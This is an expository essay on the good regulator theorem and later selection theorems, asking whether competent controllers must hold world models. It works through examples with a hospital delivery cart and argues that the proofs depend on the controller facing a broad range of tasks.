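# Task breadth as the premise that makes world-modeling necessary for competent controllers

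## The good regulator theorem and controllers that seem to have no model

The good regulator theorem is a result from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It applies to any device that acts on something else to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a brain. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators must be models of what they regulate. Until then, engineers had treated model-making as one design option among several. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain, too, must model its environment.

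Researchers still cite the theorem as settled mathematics. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) lists many of them, including a group of psychologists who concluded that the brain "must build and use a model" of its surroundings and a roboticist who advised new students that learning the best way to act entails learning a model. Since 1970, others have proved stronger results of a similar kind, called selection theorems, which let us infer something about an agent's internal structure or information from how well the agent performs. Yet some machines and simulated creatures do their jobs well with no model anyone can find. Whether they refute the theorems depends on what the theorems assume, particularly about whether a controller has to cope with many tasks or only one.

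### Controllers, worlds and models

A controller is a system that chooses actions, in response to what it observes, to bring about some outcome. "Agent" and "regulator" mean the same thing.

Suppose a small cart carries medicine along a hospital corridor with five rooms in a row, and the pharmacy is room 5. The cart is the controller, the corridor is its environment, and the state is the room where the cart currently stands. At each step the cart can drive left, drive right or wait. Because the floor is slippery, driving right moves it one room nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it where it was. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, which makes 75 numbers for the cart, most of them zero. A policy is a rule that maps what the cart has observed, and its goal if it has been given one, to an action.

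Suppose the goal is to reach the pharmacy within two steps from room 4. The best any cart can do is drive right and, if the wheels slip, drive right again, which works 99 times in 100. A cart that waits during the first step succeeds only 90 times in 100. Its regret, or its shortfall from the best achievable performance on the same task, is 0.09.

A world model is an approximation of the transition function, or of an equivalent set of predictions about the results of actions. A record that the cart is now at room 3 is a state representation, not a world model, because it carries no information about what will happen if the cart drives right.

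People can mean different things when they say a controller "has a model". Sometimes they mean only that its actions vary with the state of the world, as when the cart drives in rooms 1 to 4 and waits in room 5.

When people say a controller has a model, they sometimes mean that its policy carries information about how the world works. That information may cover only part of the transition function. Suppose an engineer watches the cart and knows that its policy is optimal for reaching room 5. She can infer that driving right leads towards room 5, but not that the wheels grip nine times in ten, because the same policy would be optimal if they gripped one time in ten.

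And sometimes they mean that the controller has an internal part that makes predictions. Before moving, such a cart would compute where each action is likely to leave it and choose an action on that basis.

A controller can have one of these properties without the others. If a wall stops the cart at room 5, a cart that only drives right gets to the pharmacy as reliably as any other. The engineer can draw the same inference from its actions as before, even though they don't vary with the state and the cart has no predicting part. Much of the dispute over the good regulator theorem comes from people citing a proof of one of these properties as if it established another.

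### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem's world is simpler than the corridor because everything happens in a single step. A system is in some state S, which varies at random, and the regulator produces an action R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z through a mapping that Conant and Ashby write as ψ. In their example, a hunter fires at a pheasant. S covers the dynamics of the bird and gun, R is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. Because ψ gives the outcome of every action in every state, it serves as this world's transition function.

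At first they describe regulation as keeping Z within a set of good outcomes, such as the shots that hit the bird. For the proof they switch to a different measure, the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and about 1.58 bits when three outcomes are equally likely. A regulator is defined as optimal if it makes H(Z) as small as possible. Entropy works even for outcomes that have no numerical scale, like the species of fish in a trawler's net.

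A small example with three states, three actions and three outcomes shows how the proof works. The outcome is (state + action) mod 3, so 3 counts as 0 and 4 counts as 1. Each state occurs a third of the time. The entries in the table are outcomes.

| State | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If a controller always takes action 0, the outcome is as random as the state, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. If a controller takes action 0 in state 0, action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2, the outcome is always 0, so its entropy is zero. The second controller's actions correspond one to one with the states, so anyone who sees the action can tell what the state is.

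The heart of the proof is a lemma. Controllers may randomise, so Conant and Ashby describe each one by the probabilities p(R|S) with which it takes each action in each state. The lemma is that if a controller is optimal, the state alone settles the outcome, whatever randomness remains in the actions. To see why, spoil the mirroring controller a little. In state 1, let it toss a coin between action 2, which gives outcome 0, and action 0, which gives outcome 1. Outcome 0 now has probability 5/6 and outcome 1 has probability 1/6, for an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a commoner one always lowers entropy, and the controller can do exactly that by favouring action 2. Once it takes action 2 every time, the entropy is back to zero. The same manoeuvre is available whenever a controller lets two different outcomes follow from one state, so no such controller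 was optimal to begin with. (If the two outcomes are equally likely, a shift in either direction does the job.)

In some worlds, two actions lead to the same outcome in a given state, so a controller can still alternate between them without raising the entropy of the outcomes. Conant and Ashby class this randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it by arbitrarily picking one of the tied actions for each state. This gives a mapping from S to R, which assigns exactly one action to each state. The theorem is therefore that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state.

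They also assume, to keep the proof short, that all optimal controllers produce the same distribution of outcomes. The small table violates this assumption, since a controller could hold the outcome at 1 or 2 as easily as at 0. The assumption matters little, because Harwood (2025) gives a more general proof without it in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

The paper's title claims more than this result, which is harder to excuse. Not every optimal regulator is a model even in the paper's own sense. Conant and Ashby concede this and add that "the ones which are not are all unnecessarily complex." Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) therefore judge in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof does not establish the title's claim, even on the paper's own terms. Thobani also doubts the word "simplest", because a controller without noise may take more work to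 build than one with some. The abstract uses the word "isomorphic", which suggests a structural match between regulator and system, but the theorem gives a mapping from states to actions that can send many states to one action.

### A controller that ignores the world and still counts

Change one column of the table, so that action 0 gives outcome 0 in every state.

| State | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
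|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A controller that takes action 0 regardless of the state achieves zero entropy, so it is optimal. It is also deterministic, and its action is a constant function of the state. It therefore meets every condition in the theorem and counts as a model of the system, even though its action carries no information about the system.

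The mirroring controller from the first table (actions 0, 2 and 1 for states 0, 1 and 2) also holds the outcome at 0 in this second world. By the theorem's standard the two controllers are equally good and equally simple, even though the mirroring controller tracks the state perfectly and the other would behave the same without its sensors.

Thobani makes the same point with a golf course sloped so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees, or at any other angle, is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is trivially a function of the hole's location. He finds no interesting sense in which the putter models that location.

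A world model would have to approximate ψ, so the next question is how much these controllers reveal about ψ. An observer who knows that a controller holds the outcome at 0, and who sees what it does in each state, learns three of the nine entries in the table, the ones for the actions the controller takes. This is true of both the constant controller and the mirroring one. The theorem is only about whether actions vary with the state, which is a poor guide to how much a policy reveals about how the world works.

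*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), a blog post, is the best-known critique along these lines. Wentworth considers the original paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he has seen on a piece of mathematics. His first complaint is that the paper opens with a regulator that receives information about disturbances by some route, but the mathematics assumes it observes the state S itself, which real controllers rarely can. Harwood gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits, of which the regulator can observe five, so the original theorem does not apply.

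The other complaint is about the word "model". If a regulator receives the state as input, its output can easily be a function of the state. Wentworth points out that even a regulator that just copies its input to its output would count as a model, however complex the system.

The assumption that the controller observes the state perfectly is the easier one to remove. Wentworth did so for controllers that maximise expected utility, and Harwood for controllers that minimise entropy. In both versions, the best controller without needless variation behaves as if it first worked out how probable each state is, given what it can observe, and then acted on those probabilities alone. Harwood stresses that such results constrain only inputs and outputs, so the controller could be a plain lookup table inside. He also notes that a good regulator may still map every observation to the same action. Even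 a controller that did compute those probabilities would have an estimate of the present state, which falls short of a model of what its actions do. To show that a controller must store something substantial, Wentworth had to add the condition that it doesn't know in advance which task it will face.

Requiring a one-to-one match between the controller and the outside system would exclude constant controllers. The internal model principle, a more rigorous descendant of the theorem in control theory, reaches roughly that conclusion. Under certain conditions, distinct states of the outside system must correspond to distinct states of the controller, and the controller's states must follow a regular course of their own. Thobani objects that a bicycle's suspension can meet all the principle's conditions. Each height of the road under the front wheel compresses the spring to a different length,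 and the conditions hold if the bumps die away in a suitable pattern. But nobody can use the spring to predict the road, and without the road the spring stays still. He concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that the controller can use to guide what it does. Neither theorem comes near to establishing that a controller needs an internal part that makes such predictions.

Another worry is that entropy measures how consistent an outcome is, not how good it is. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the outcome varies. A regulator that does nothing gets garbage every day, so it has lower entropy and counts as the good regulator. Another commenter replied that "regulator" here means something that keeps an output regular, and that Conant and Ashby openly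 define success this way. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it doesn't justify citing the theorem as a fact about competence. Wentworth offered a better defence in the same thread, arguing that for any utility with an upper limit, one can construct an outcome variable whose entropy falls exactly as expected utility rises, for instance by attaching more coin flips to worse results. He agreed, however, that the original proof doesn't work with this construction, because it requires state and action to determine the outcome completely.

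The paper has well over a thousand citations despite these gaps, which is a bit puzzling. A commenter on Wentworth's post suspected that most people read the confident title and assumed somebody else had checked the paper. The commenter quoted the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on its notation and unclear hypotheses and ended up writing down his own guess at the theorem.

### Machines with no model in sight

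The thermostat is an everyday counterexample. It keeps a room warm by switching the heater on when the temperature drops below the set point and off when it rises above it. It doesn't store how fast heat leaks through the walls or how strong the heater is, and it makes no forecasts.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg extended the idea in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about fourteen imaginary machines of increasing complexity. One of the first has two light sensors and two driven wheels, with a wire from each sensor to a wheel. If each wire runs to the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away from light. If the wires cross, it turns towards light and speeds up as it approaches. Somebody who saw only the behaviour might well describe the first vehicle as timid and the second as aggressive, and might start to speculate about what they know, although each has only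 two wires connecting its sensors to its wheels.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built a research programme on a similar idea. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he argued that a robot does better to sense the world afresh at each moment than to consult a stored description of it. His position was less absolute than the title suggests. The retrospective *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reproduces passages in which he describes the assumption that a machine needs an "objective model of the world with individuated entities", each tracked over time, and remarks that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all. His robots are therefore evidence that a machine can get around competently without a detailed inventory of its surroundings, but not that it can do so with no internal representation.

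Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's vehicles and Randall Beer's simulated agents as systems that apparently contradict the 1970 claim. They respond with their own theorem, in which the model may be trivial.

These machines are consistent with the good regulator theorem as Conant and Ashby proved it. The thermostat's action is a function of the temperature, and the vehicle's is a function of the light, so both are "models" in the theorem's permissive sense, as is the constant controller. The machines are counterexamples to the reading that made the theorem famous, that every competent controller must build a model of its environment and use it to predict, but the theorem never supported that reading.

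People who know control engineering tend to object instead that the theorem hardly applies to the controllers they deal with. In the discussion under Harwood's post, a critic asked for one practical example of the set-up and listed what it leaves out. It doesn't include time, the regulator never observes the outcome Z that it is supposed to regulate, Z never affects the system, and nothing outside the description ever interferes. A real thermostat, by contrast, measures the temperature it is trying to hold and repeatedly corrects it, and the critic concluded that all of control theory falls outside the theorem's scope. Harwood answered that the set-up is a toy model and that he was interested in the theory of agents, not in better thermostats.

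Conant and Ashby distinguish error-controlled regulation, which corrects the outcome after it has drifted, from regulation that responds to the cause of the disturbance before any drift occurs. In their example, if a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But the cow's skin usually registers cold air first, so it begins to warm itself before its blood has cooled. They call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some error must happen before it can be corrected, so the entropy of the outcome never reaches zero. They maintain that the theorem covers both kinds of regulation, but Wentworth considers its content trivial for feedback control. Feedback on error is the core of control engineering, so the engineers seem to be right that a theorem about ideal one-shot regulation has little bearing on whether a working feedback controller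 needs a world model.

A forum post by a graduate student at Illinois, where Conant and Ashby did their work, gives some idea of how engineers regard the theorem. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* reports that neither a friend nor a teacher in electrical engineering recognised the internal model principle by name, and that the teacher, on hearing it explained, called the result trivial. This is a sample of only two people, and a skewed one by the post's own account. The post is more useful on model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without estimating the transition function. Such a program needs a good value function, an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each state. For one fixed goal that may be all it needs, and regulator theorems, properly read, don't conflict with this. Wentworth replied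 that he fully endorsed this view of the original theorem and, at least to some extent, of his own version.

### The argument from breadth

In the first table, the outcome is (state + action) mod 3. We can keep that world and change the controller's task by giving it a target of 0, 1 or 2 along with the state and requiring it to produce the target outcome. Its policy now has nine entries, one for each pair of state and target. In state 1, for example, it takes action 2 for target 0, action 0 for target 1 and action 1 for target 2. An observer who knows that the controller always succeeds can infer all nine entries of the transition function ψ from this policy, compared with only three when the sole target was 0.

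Defenders of the selection theorems can appeal to that difference when someone offers a thermostat as a counterexample. Their defence rests on the breadth premise, the assumption that a controller must perform well on many goals or in many environments, not just on one fixed task.

1. The sound proofs that a competent controller must have a substantial world model, one that captures the transition function or a good part of it, rely on the breadth premise.
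2. Some competent controllers are narrow: they perform well on one fixed task, and nothing requires them to do anything else.
3. Those proofs therefore don't apply to narrow controllers.
4. So a narrow controller with a weak world model, or with none, is no counterexample to them.

The thermostat makes the second premise hard to deny. The first is a claim about particular proofs, and it would fail if someone showed that a single fixed goal, perhaps a sufficiently difficult one, already forces a controller to have a rich world model. Even if both premises hold, the defence gives up the "every" in Conant and Ashby's title. It also avoids a counterexample by narrowing what the theorem covers, which can be done for any theorem and can leave it covering nothing of interest.

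## When a controller does not know which task is coming

A controller that receives its target together with the state of the world can look up the right action without storing either. In Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, in the last part of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the controller receives information about the world first and its target only later, so it needs a memory in the meantime. Wentworth proves that, under four conditions, this memory must preserve the controller's whole belief about the state of the world and nothing else.

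### Two rounds of information

Suppose the hospital cart passes a lamp beside the lift each morning, and the lamp is red, amber or green. Each afternoon, when the lamp is off, a dispatcher sends the cart a message and the cart has to act.

In Wentworth's notation, the state S is whether the lift is working (1) or not (0). The early data X is the colour of the lamp, and M is whatever the cart stores about it. The later data Y is the dispatcher's message, and R is the cart's action. The outcome depends on S, Y and R, but not directly on X. Y could be any kind of information, but Wentworth describes it as choosing which game the controller plays, because it changes which actions lead to good outcomes.

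He sets four conditions:

1. The controller plays optimally, meaning that it maximises expected utility.
2. Information arrives in two rounds, and the controller has to carry something over from the first to the second.
3. Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal play allows.
4. Y can choose from a rich enough set of games.

A posterior is the set of probabilities that the controller should assign to the system's possible states after seeing the early data. For the fourth condition, a set of games is rich enough if, for every two different posteriors that the early data can produce, at least one game has a different optimal strategy under each. We call such a game a separating task for those two posteriors. Each pair needs only one separating task, and the same game can separate many pairs.

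### Three lamps and a ticket

The three colours are equally likely. The lift works with probability 0.1 after red, 0.3 after amber and 0.9 after green.

Suppose the dispatcher only ever asks the cart to guess whether the lift is working, and the cart scores a point for each correct guess. The best guess is "not working" after red or amber and "working" after green. The cart therefore needs only two memory states, one for red or amber and one for green. It is in the first state two thirds of the time, so the entropy of its memory is 0.918 bits. Red and amber justify different beliefs about the lift, but forgetting which of them it saw does not lower the cart's score.

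Now suppose that on some afternoons the dispatcher offers a ticket instead. It costs 0.2 and pays 1 if the lift is working, so it is worth buying whenever the probability is above 0.2. On average, buying it loses 0.1 after red, gains 0.1 after amber and gains 0.7 after green. The cart can't tell in the morning which message it will get, so it has to be ready for both. It must distinguish red from amber for the ticket and amber from green for the guess, so optimal play now takes three memory states, or 1.585 bits.

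Finally, the dispatcher adds a thousand more tickets with the same prize, at prices strictly between 0.3 and 0.9.

| Lamp | Chance that the lift works | Best guess | Ticket at 0.2 | Tickets between 0.3 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.1 | not working | refuse | refuse all |
| Amber | 0.3 | not working | buy | refuse all |
| Green | 0.9 | working | buy | buy all |

All thousand tickets separate amber from green, as the guess already did. The cart faces 1,002 possible games instead of two, but it still needs only 1.585 bits. If the dispatcher withdrew the ticket at 0.2 and kept the other thousand, 0.918 bits would be enough again. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of breadth, at least for this theorem.

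A ticket separates two beliefs if its price lies strictly between them, and the guess works like a ticket priced at 0.5. A price of exactly 0.3 would not separate red from amber, because buying and refusing would be equally good after amber, so the cart could make the same choice as after red. So "a different optimal strategy" has to mean that no strategy is optimal under both beliefs.

Tickets also work for systems with more than two states. Two different posteriors must assign different probabilities to at least one state, and a ticket on that state, priced between those probabilities, distinguishes them. A rich enough set of games therefore exists for any such system, although it may need many prices if the early data can produce many posteriors.

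### Why the memory must match the posterior

The proof shows, in two parts, that the memory needs to distinguish observations if and only if they lead to different posteriors.

For the first half, add a blue lamp to the panel, and suppose that blue, like green, means the lift works with probability 0.9. If the dispatcher's message carries no news about the lift, the best action r in game y is the one that maximises

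Σₛ P(S = s | X = x) · u(s, r, y)

where u is the utility of taking action r in state s when the game is y. The lamp's colour x enters this expression only through the posterior. Blue and green therefore set the cart the same problem in every game. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that each problem has a single best solution, so the cart's whole strategy, its list of actions for every possible message, is the same after blue as after green. Storing the difference would be a waste, and the third condition rules out waste.

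Without the assumption of a single best solution, the cart might break a tie one way after blue and the other way after green. But it would have to remember which colour it saw, and the minimal memory wouldn't store that either. Wentworth says the full argument with ties takes some effort and doesn't yield much insight.

The second half relies on richness. If two colours have different posteriors, as red and amber do, some game has a different optimal strategy for each. Here that game is the ticket at 0.2. When the message arrives, the cart has to choose using only M and the message. M must therefore differ between red and amber, because otherwise the cart would treat the ticket the same way on both days and be wrong on one of them.

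Together, the two halves show that two observations give the same M if and only if they give the same posterior. Wentworth calls M isomorphic to the posterior, meaning that the two correspond one to one, however the controller encodes M.

*Natural Abstraction*, a forum post from 2023, reaches the same result by a different argument. It starts from the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision-maker exactly when the second can be produced from the first by discarding or scrambling some of its contents. The post extends this comparison to memories of a system that the controller observes indirectly. The smallest memory that is at least as good as any other for every utility function has one state for each distinct posterior. Any smaller memory has to put two observations with different posteriors in the same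 state, and one can always construct a utility function for which this lowers the controller's expected utility.

### Removing the conditions

If the controller knows in the morning which single game is coming, it doesn't need to store a belief. If the only game is to guess, the cart can work out its guess as soon as it sees the lamp and store only "working" or "not working". If the only game is the ticket at 0.2, it can store only "buy" or "refuse". *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* makes the more general point that under one fixed utility function, the minimal requirement is to model the utility.

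A single game can still be rich enough if its actions are sufficiently fine-grained. Suppose the dispatcher always asks for a number between 0 and 1, and penalises the cart by the square of the difference between that number and S. The expected penalty is smallest when the number equals the probability that the lift is working. The best answers are therefore 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, so the cart has to distinguish all three colours. For this theorem, breadth means that the tasks the controller might face together separate all the beliefs it might hold. Many ordinary tasks with a few possible actions each can do this, as can one very demanding task.

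The other half of the proof needs a restriction on storage to make M a summary rather than an archive. Without one, a cart that sees a blue lamp on the panel could record the colour itself, or keep a film of the whole morning. M would then distinguish blue from green, even though the difference has no bearing on the lift. Anyone who knew what the colours mean could still work out the posterior from M, but M would no longer correspond to the posterior, and the cart might not have turned the film into a belief before the message arrived.

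If the lamp and the message arrive together, the cart doesn't need M. It can look up its action in a table with six entries, one for each pairing of the three original colours with the guess or the ticket at 0.2. It then behaves exactly like a cart that stored a belief in the morning. If the lamp is still lit in the afternoon, the cart can look again, as Brooks recommended for robots, instead of storing anything.

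The theorem does not cover a thermostat, for two reasons. A thermostat has only one game, with two actions, and it reads the temperature at the moment it has to act.

### Optimal play with the smallest memory

The theorem requires perfect play, and small departures from it can greatly change what a controller has to remember. Suppose the cart merges red and amber. In the merged state, the chance that the lift works is 0.2, the same as the price of the ticket, so the cart's expected gain is zero whether it buys or refuses. A cart that kept the colours apart would gain 0.1 after amber. Amber comes up a third of the time, so merging loses an average of 0.033 per ticket offered. If the dispatcher offers the ticket one day in a hundred, the average loss is about 0.0003 a day. The merging cart is still not optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but a process that selected carts by their measured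 performance would probably never detect the difference.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version that applies even when play is imperfect. If a controller treats histories as the same when they call for opposite and confident bets, it must lose performance in proportion to how often such bets come up.

The theorem minimises memory only among controllers that play optimally, so it also does not describe a trade-off between performance and memory. Keeping amber apart from red takes an extra two thirds of a bit. If the dispatcher offers the ticket every other day, that distinction earns the cart about 0.017 a day, so a designer who had to pay more than 0.025 a day for each bit would do better to merge the colours.

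A controller may also have too little memory to satisfy the theorem. If the cart has only two memory states, merging red with amber is best for the guess, while merging amber with green is best for the ticket. *Natural Abstraction* shows more generally that, below the size needed for optimal play, no single summary is the best of its size for every utility function. Even for one utility function, the best summary can change completely as memory grows. In one of the post's examples, the best three-part and four-part summaries have no information in common.

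These restrictions matter for the most ambitious use of the theorem. One reader of Wentworth's post concluded that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will "build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". On this reading, the training data is X, the network's weights are M, and each new input is Y. But ordinary training doesn't produce optimal play or minimize the information in the weights. The second problem is less serious, because the conclusion needs only the second half of the proof, which doesn't require minimal storage. The conclusion still depends on how close the network comes to optimal play and on whether its tasks separate the relevant beliefs, and the theorem can't establish either for a particular network.

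### A belief about the lift, not a model of how it works

Wentworth writes that M has to store "exactly the posterior". *Natural Abstraction* disputes this, and the cart is a counterexample. M only has to take a different value for each colour, so the cart could store A, B or C, and the letter B does not encode the number 0.3. Suppose an engineer replaces the panel, and the lift now works with probability 0.15 after red, 0.4 after amber and 0.8 after green. The same three letters are still an optimal memory, and the same actions are still optimal, both for the guess and for the ticket at 0.2.

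According to the post, the missing information belongs to the controller as a whole. A controller that can play optimally for any utility function must somehow match each memory state to the right probabilities, or it would choose wrongly in some game. But that match can be computed in advance or built in, so it doesn't have to pass through M, and the controller doesn't have to learn it from what it observes.

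The thousand extra tickets require no new memory, but they constrain the rule that turns memory into action, because the cart must refuse all of them after amber and buy all of them after green. From the guess and the ticket at 0.2 alone, an observer who knows that the cart plays optimally can infer only that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.5 after amber and above 0.5 after green. If the extra prices are evenly spread, the observer can use the cart's responses to the extra tickets to narrow this to between 0.2 and about 0.3 after amber, and to about 0.9 or more after green.

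Nayebi proves in general that even perfect play on every possible even-odds bet, like the guess, can leave the underlying probabilities undetermined, whereas bets at many thresholds, like the tickets at many prices, reveal them. With perfect play, ten evenly spaced thresholds are enough to fix a probability to within about 0.05.

Even with the right numbers attached, M represents only whether the lift is working now, not what would happen if the cart pressed the call button or held the doors open. The utility u contains the consequences of each action, and the theorem takes u as given, along with the probabilities that connect the lamp to the lift. M is therefore a probabilistic representation of the state, not an approximation of the transition function. In a later summary, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, Wentworth describes the result as showing that the system includes "an explicit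 Bayesian world model". That is reasonable if a world model means a probability distribution over states of the world, but readers could easily take it as a claim about learned dynamics, which the theorem doesn't support.

Wentworth's S can be any unknown fact, including one about how the world works. Suppose S is whether the cart's wheels grip nine times in ten or one time in ten, and X is a record of the morning's drives. M would then have to preserve a belief about the transition function, provided that different beliefs about grip call for different choices in some afternoon game. One such game would be deciding whether to buy a ticket that pays if the cart gets from room 4 to room 5 in one step, at a price between the ticket's expected payouts under the two beliefs. Reaching room 5 as soon as possible would not qualify, since driving right is best under either belief.

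## Many goals in one environment

Wentworth's theorem is about what a controller must remember of the world's present state, and it takes the consequences of actions as given. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved a theorem about those consequences for agents that can achieve many different goals in a single environment. An observer can work out the environment's whole transition function, to within a known error, by giving such an agent well-chosen goals and watching its first move for each. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information, however the agent was produced.

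Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from an environment and a policy. In this result, the observer infers the environment from the goals and the policy.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. It also requires that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, that the agent always observes the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The hospital corridor meets these conditions, since the cart can drive both ways and always observes which room it is in.

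The simplest goals specify a set of states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually, with no deadline. Richens and colleagues build larger goals from these. A sequence lists sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and a composite goal requires the agent to complete any one of several sequences. "Visit room 2 and then room 4, or room 4 and then room 2" is a composite goal. Goal depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, so this goal has a depth of two.

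The agent's policy takes the goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns one action, with no randomness. Perfection would be too much to ask of it, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the best probability that any policy can reach)

The failure rate is regret as a fraction of the best achievable performance. The cart that wasted its first step on the way to the pharmacy succeeded 90 times in 100 when 99 was possible, so its failure rate was about 0.09. If the best policy achieves a goal one time in a thousand, a cart that achieves it one time in two thousand has a failure rate of 0.5.

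### How one choice reveals a probability

Suppose somebody spills water outside room 3. Driving right from room 3 now takes the cart to room 4 with probability p = 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in room 3. An observer wants to find p from the cart's policy alone.

The observer gives the cart a goal it can meet in two ways. The cart can wait now, then try driving right from room 3 ten times and reach room 4 at most k times. Or it can drive left now, then make the same ten tries and reach room 4 more than k times. The first action commits the cart to one alternative, so if it waits first and then reaches room 4 more than k times, it fails.

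After that, the cart cannot affect its chances as long as it keeps returning to room 3. There is no deadline, and every room is reachable from every other, so a cart that keeps heading for room 3 eventually gets there with probability 1. It can therefore always complete the ten tries, each of which succeeds with probability 0.7. The best achievable chance of success under each alternative is thus a binomial probability, and p is the only feature of the corridor that affects it.

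| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | drive left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | drive left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | wait |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | wait |

As the observer raises k from 0, an optimal cart keeps driving left until k reaches 7, then switches to waiting. The switch comes at the median number of successes. A median of 7 in ten tries means p is between about 0.64 and 0.74. The observer can narrow this range by asking about more tries.

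A cart with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at 7 too. Waiting when k is 6 would give it a 0.35 chance of success instead of 0.65, a failure rate of 0.46. Driving left when k is 7 would give it 0.38 instead of 0.62, a failure rate of 0.38. If the theorem allowed a failure rate of 0.4, the cart could switch at either 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate would be less precise.

The cart has to commit before its first try, so it must already know how slippery the floor is when the goal arrives and can't use the ten tries to find out. A cart that learned quickly on the job might be very useful in a hospital and still do badly on these goals. These goals also come close to requiring the cart to state the probability of the transition, which raises the worry that the premise already contains the conclusion.

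Each try adds two sub-goals, one for driving right from room 3 and one for the result, so ten tries plus the opening action make a goal of depth 21. The theorem as stated assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only a few goals for each transition, roughly one for each value of k. With ten useful values of k, an observer could recover all 75 of the corridor's transition probabilities from at most 750 questions.

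### The error bound

For a transition with true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11, which allows five tries, and at most 0.075 at depth 101, which allows fifty.

The square root comes from the standard deviation of the binomial distribution. In m tries, the average number of successes is mp, with a standard deviation of √(mp(1 − p)). For a perfect agent, the switch comes at the median, which is never more than one standard deviation from the average. A failure rate of δ increases this maximum distance by a factor of 1/√(1 − δ). Dividing the distance by m converts it from a number of successes to a probability, and replacing m with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound.

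The error bound can be small even for an agent that often fails. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving each goal, but at depth 101 the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.22. When k is far from the median, one alternative is so much more likely than the other that even this agent must choose it. If a transition is certain or impossible, the bound is zero for any δ below 1, because the agent can never choose an alternative that has no chance of success.

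Richens and colleagues also show that, for small δ and large n, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n. For a perfect agent (δ = 0), only the 1/n term remains, so the error shrinks much faster than the general bound suggests.

This conclusion is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's. Their theorem counts a constant policy as a model, whereas here the policy determines an approximation to every transition probability. The conclusion also differs from the representation theorems of decision theory, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, which show that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if it held certain beliefs, which need not be true. Here the observer recovers the actual environment, because the theorem defines success by the agent's performance in that environment. If we instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible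 according to its own model, the observer can use the same questions to recover that model, whether or not it is accurate.

Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A vast lookup table from goals to actions would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. They nevertheless conclude that there is no "model-free path" to agents that can generalise to long-horizon tasks. This is right if it means that any such agent will contain the information in a world model. Model-free training might still produce such an agent, with the world model spread across its policy.

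### A million goals that force no model

A myopic agent is competent only at goals that its next step settles, such as "be in room 4 or room 5 after this move". Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent does not need a world model.

Such an agent only needs to know, for each current state and set of target states, which action is most likely to land it in that set. The corridor has five rooms and 32 possible sets of target rooms, so a table of 160 best actions is enough. The proof shows that this table does not bound any transition probability.

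Richens and colleagues construct another environment in which every action has the same effect. In room 3, driving right, driving left and waiting might all lead to room 4 with probability 0.01, or all with probability 0.99. No action is better than any other, so any table of actions is optimal, including the cart's. An observer who has only the cart's table therefore can't tell whether driving right leads to room 4 with probability 0.01, 0.7 or 0.99.

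An observer can still make weak comparisons between actions under this construction. If an optimal cart in room 3 drives right when its target is room 4, then driving right must be at least as likely as waiting to get it there. This holds in the corridor and also in the constructed environment, where the two actions are equally likely to succeed. The cart's policy therefore contains some information about the transition function, since it excludes every environment in which waiting works better. But the observer can't rule out a tie or tell from the comparison how likely either action is to succeed.

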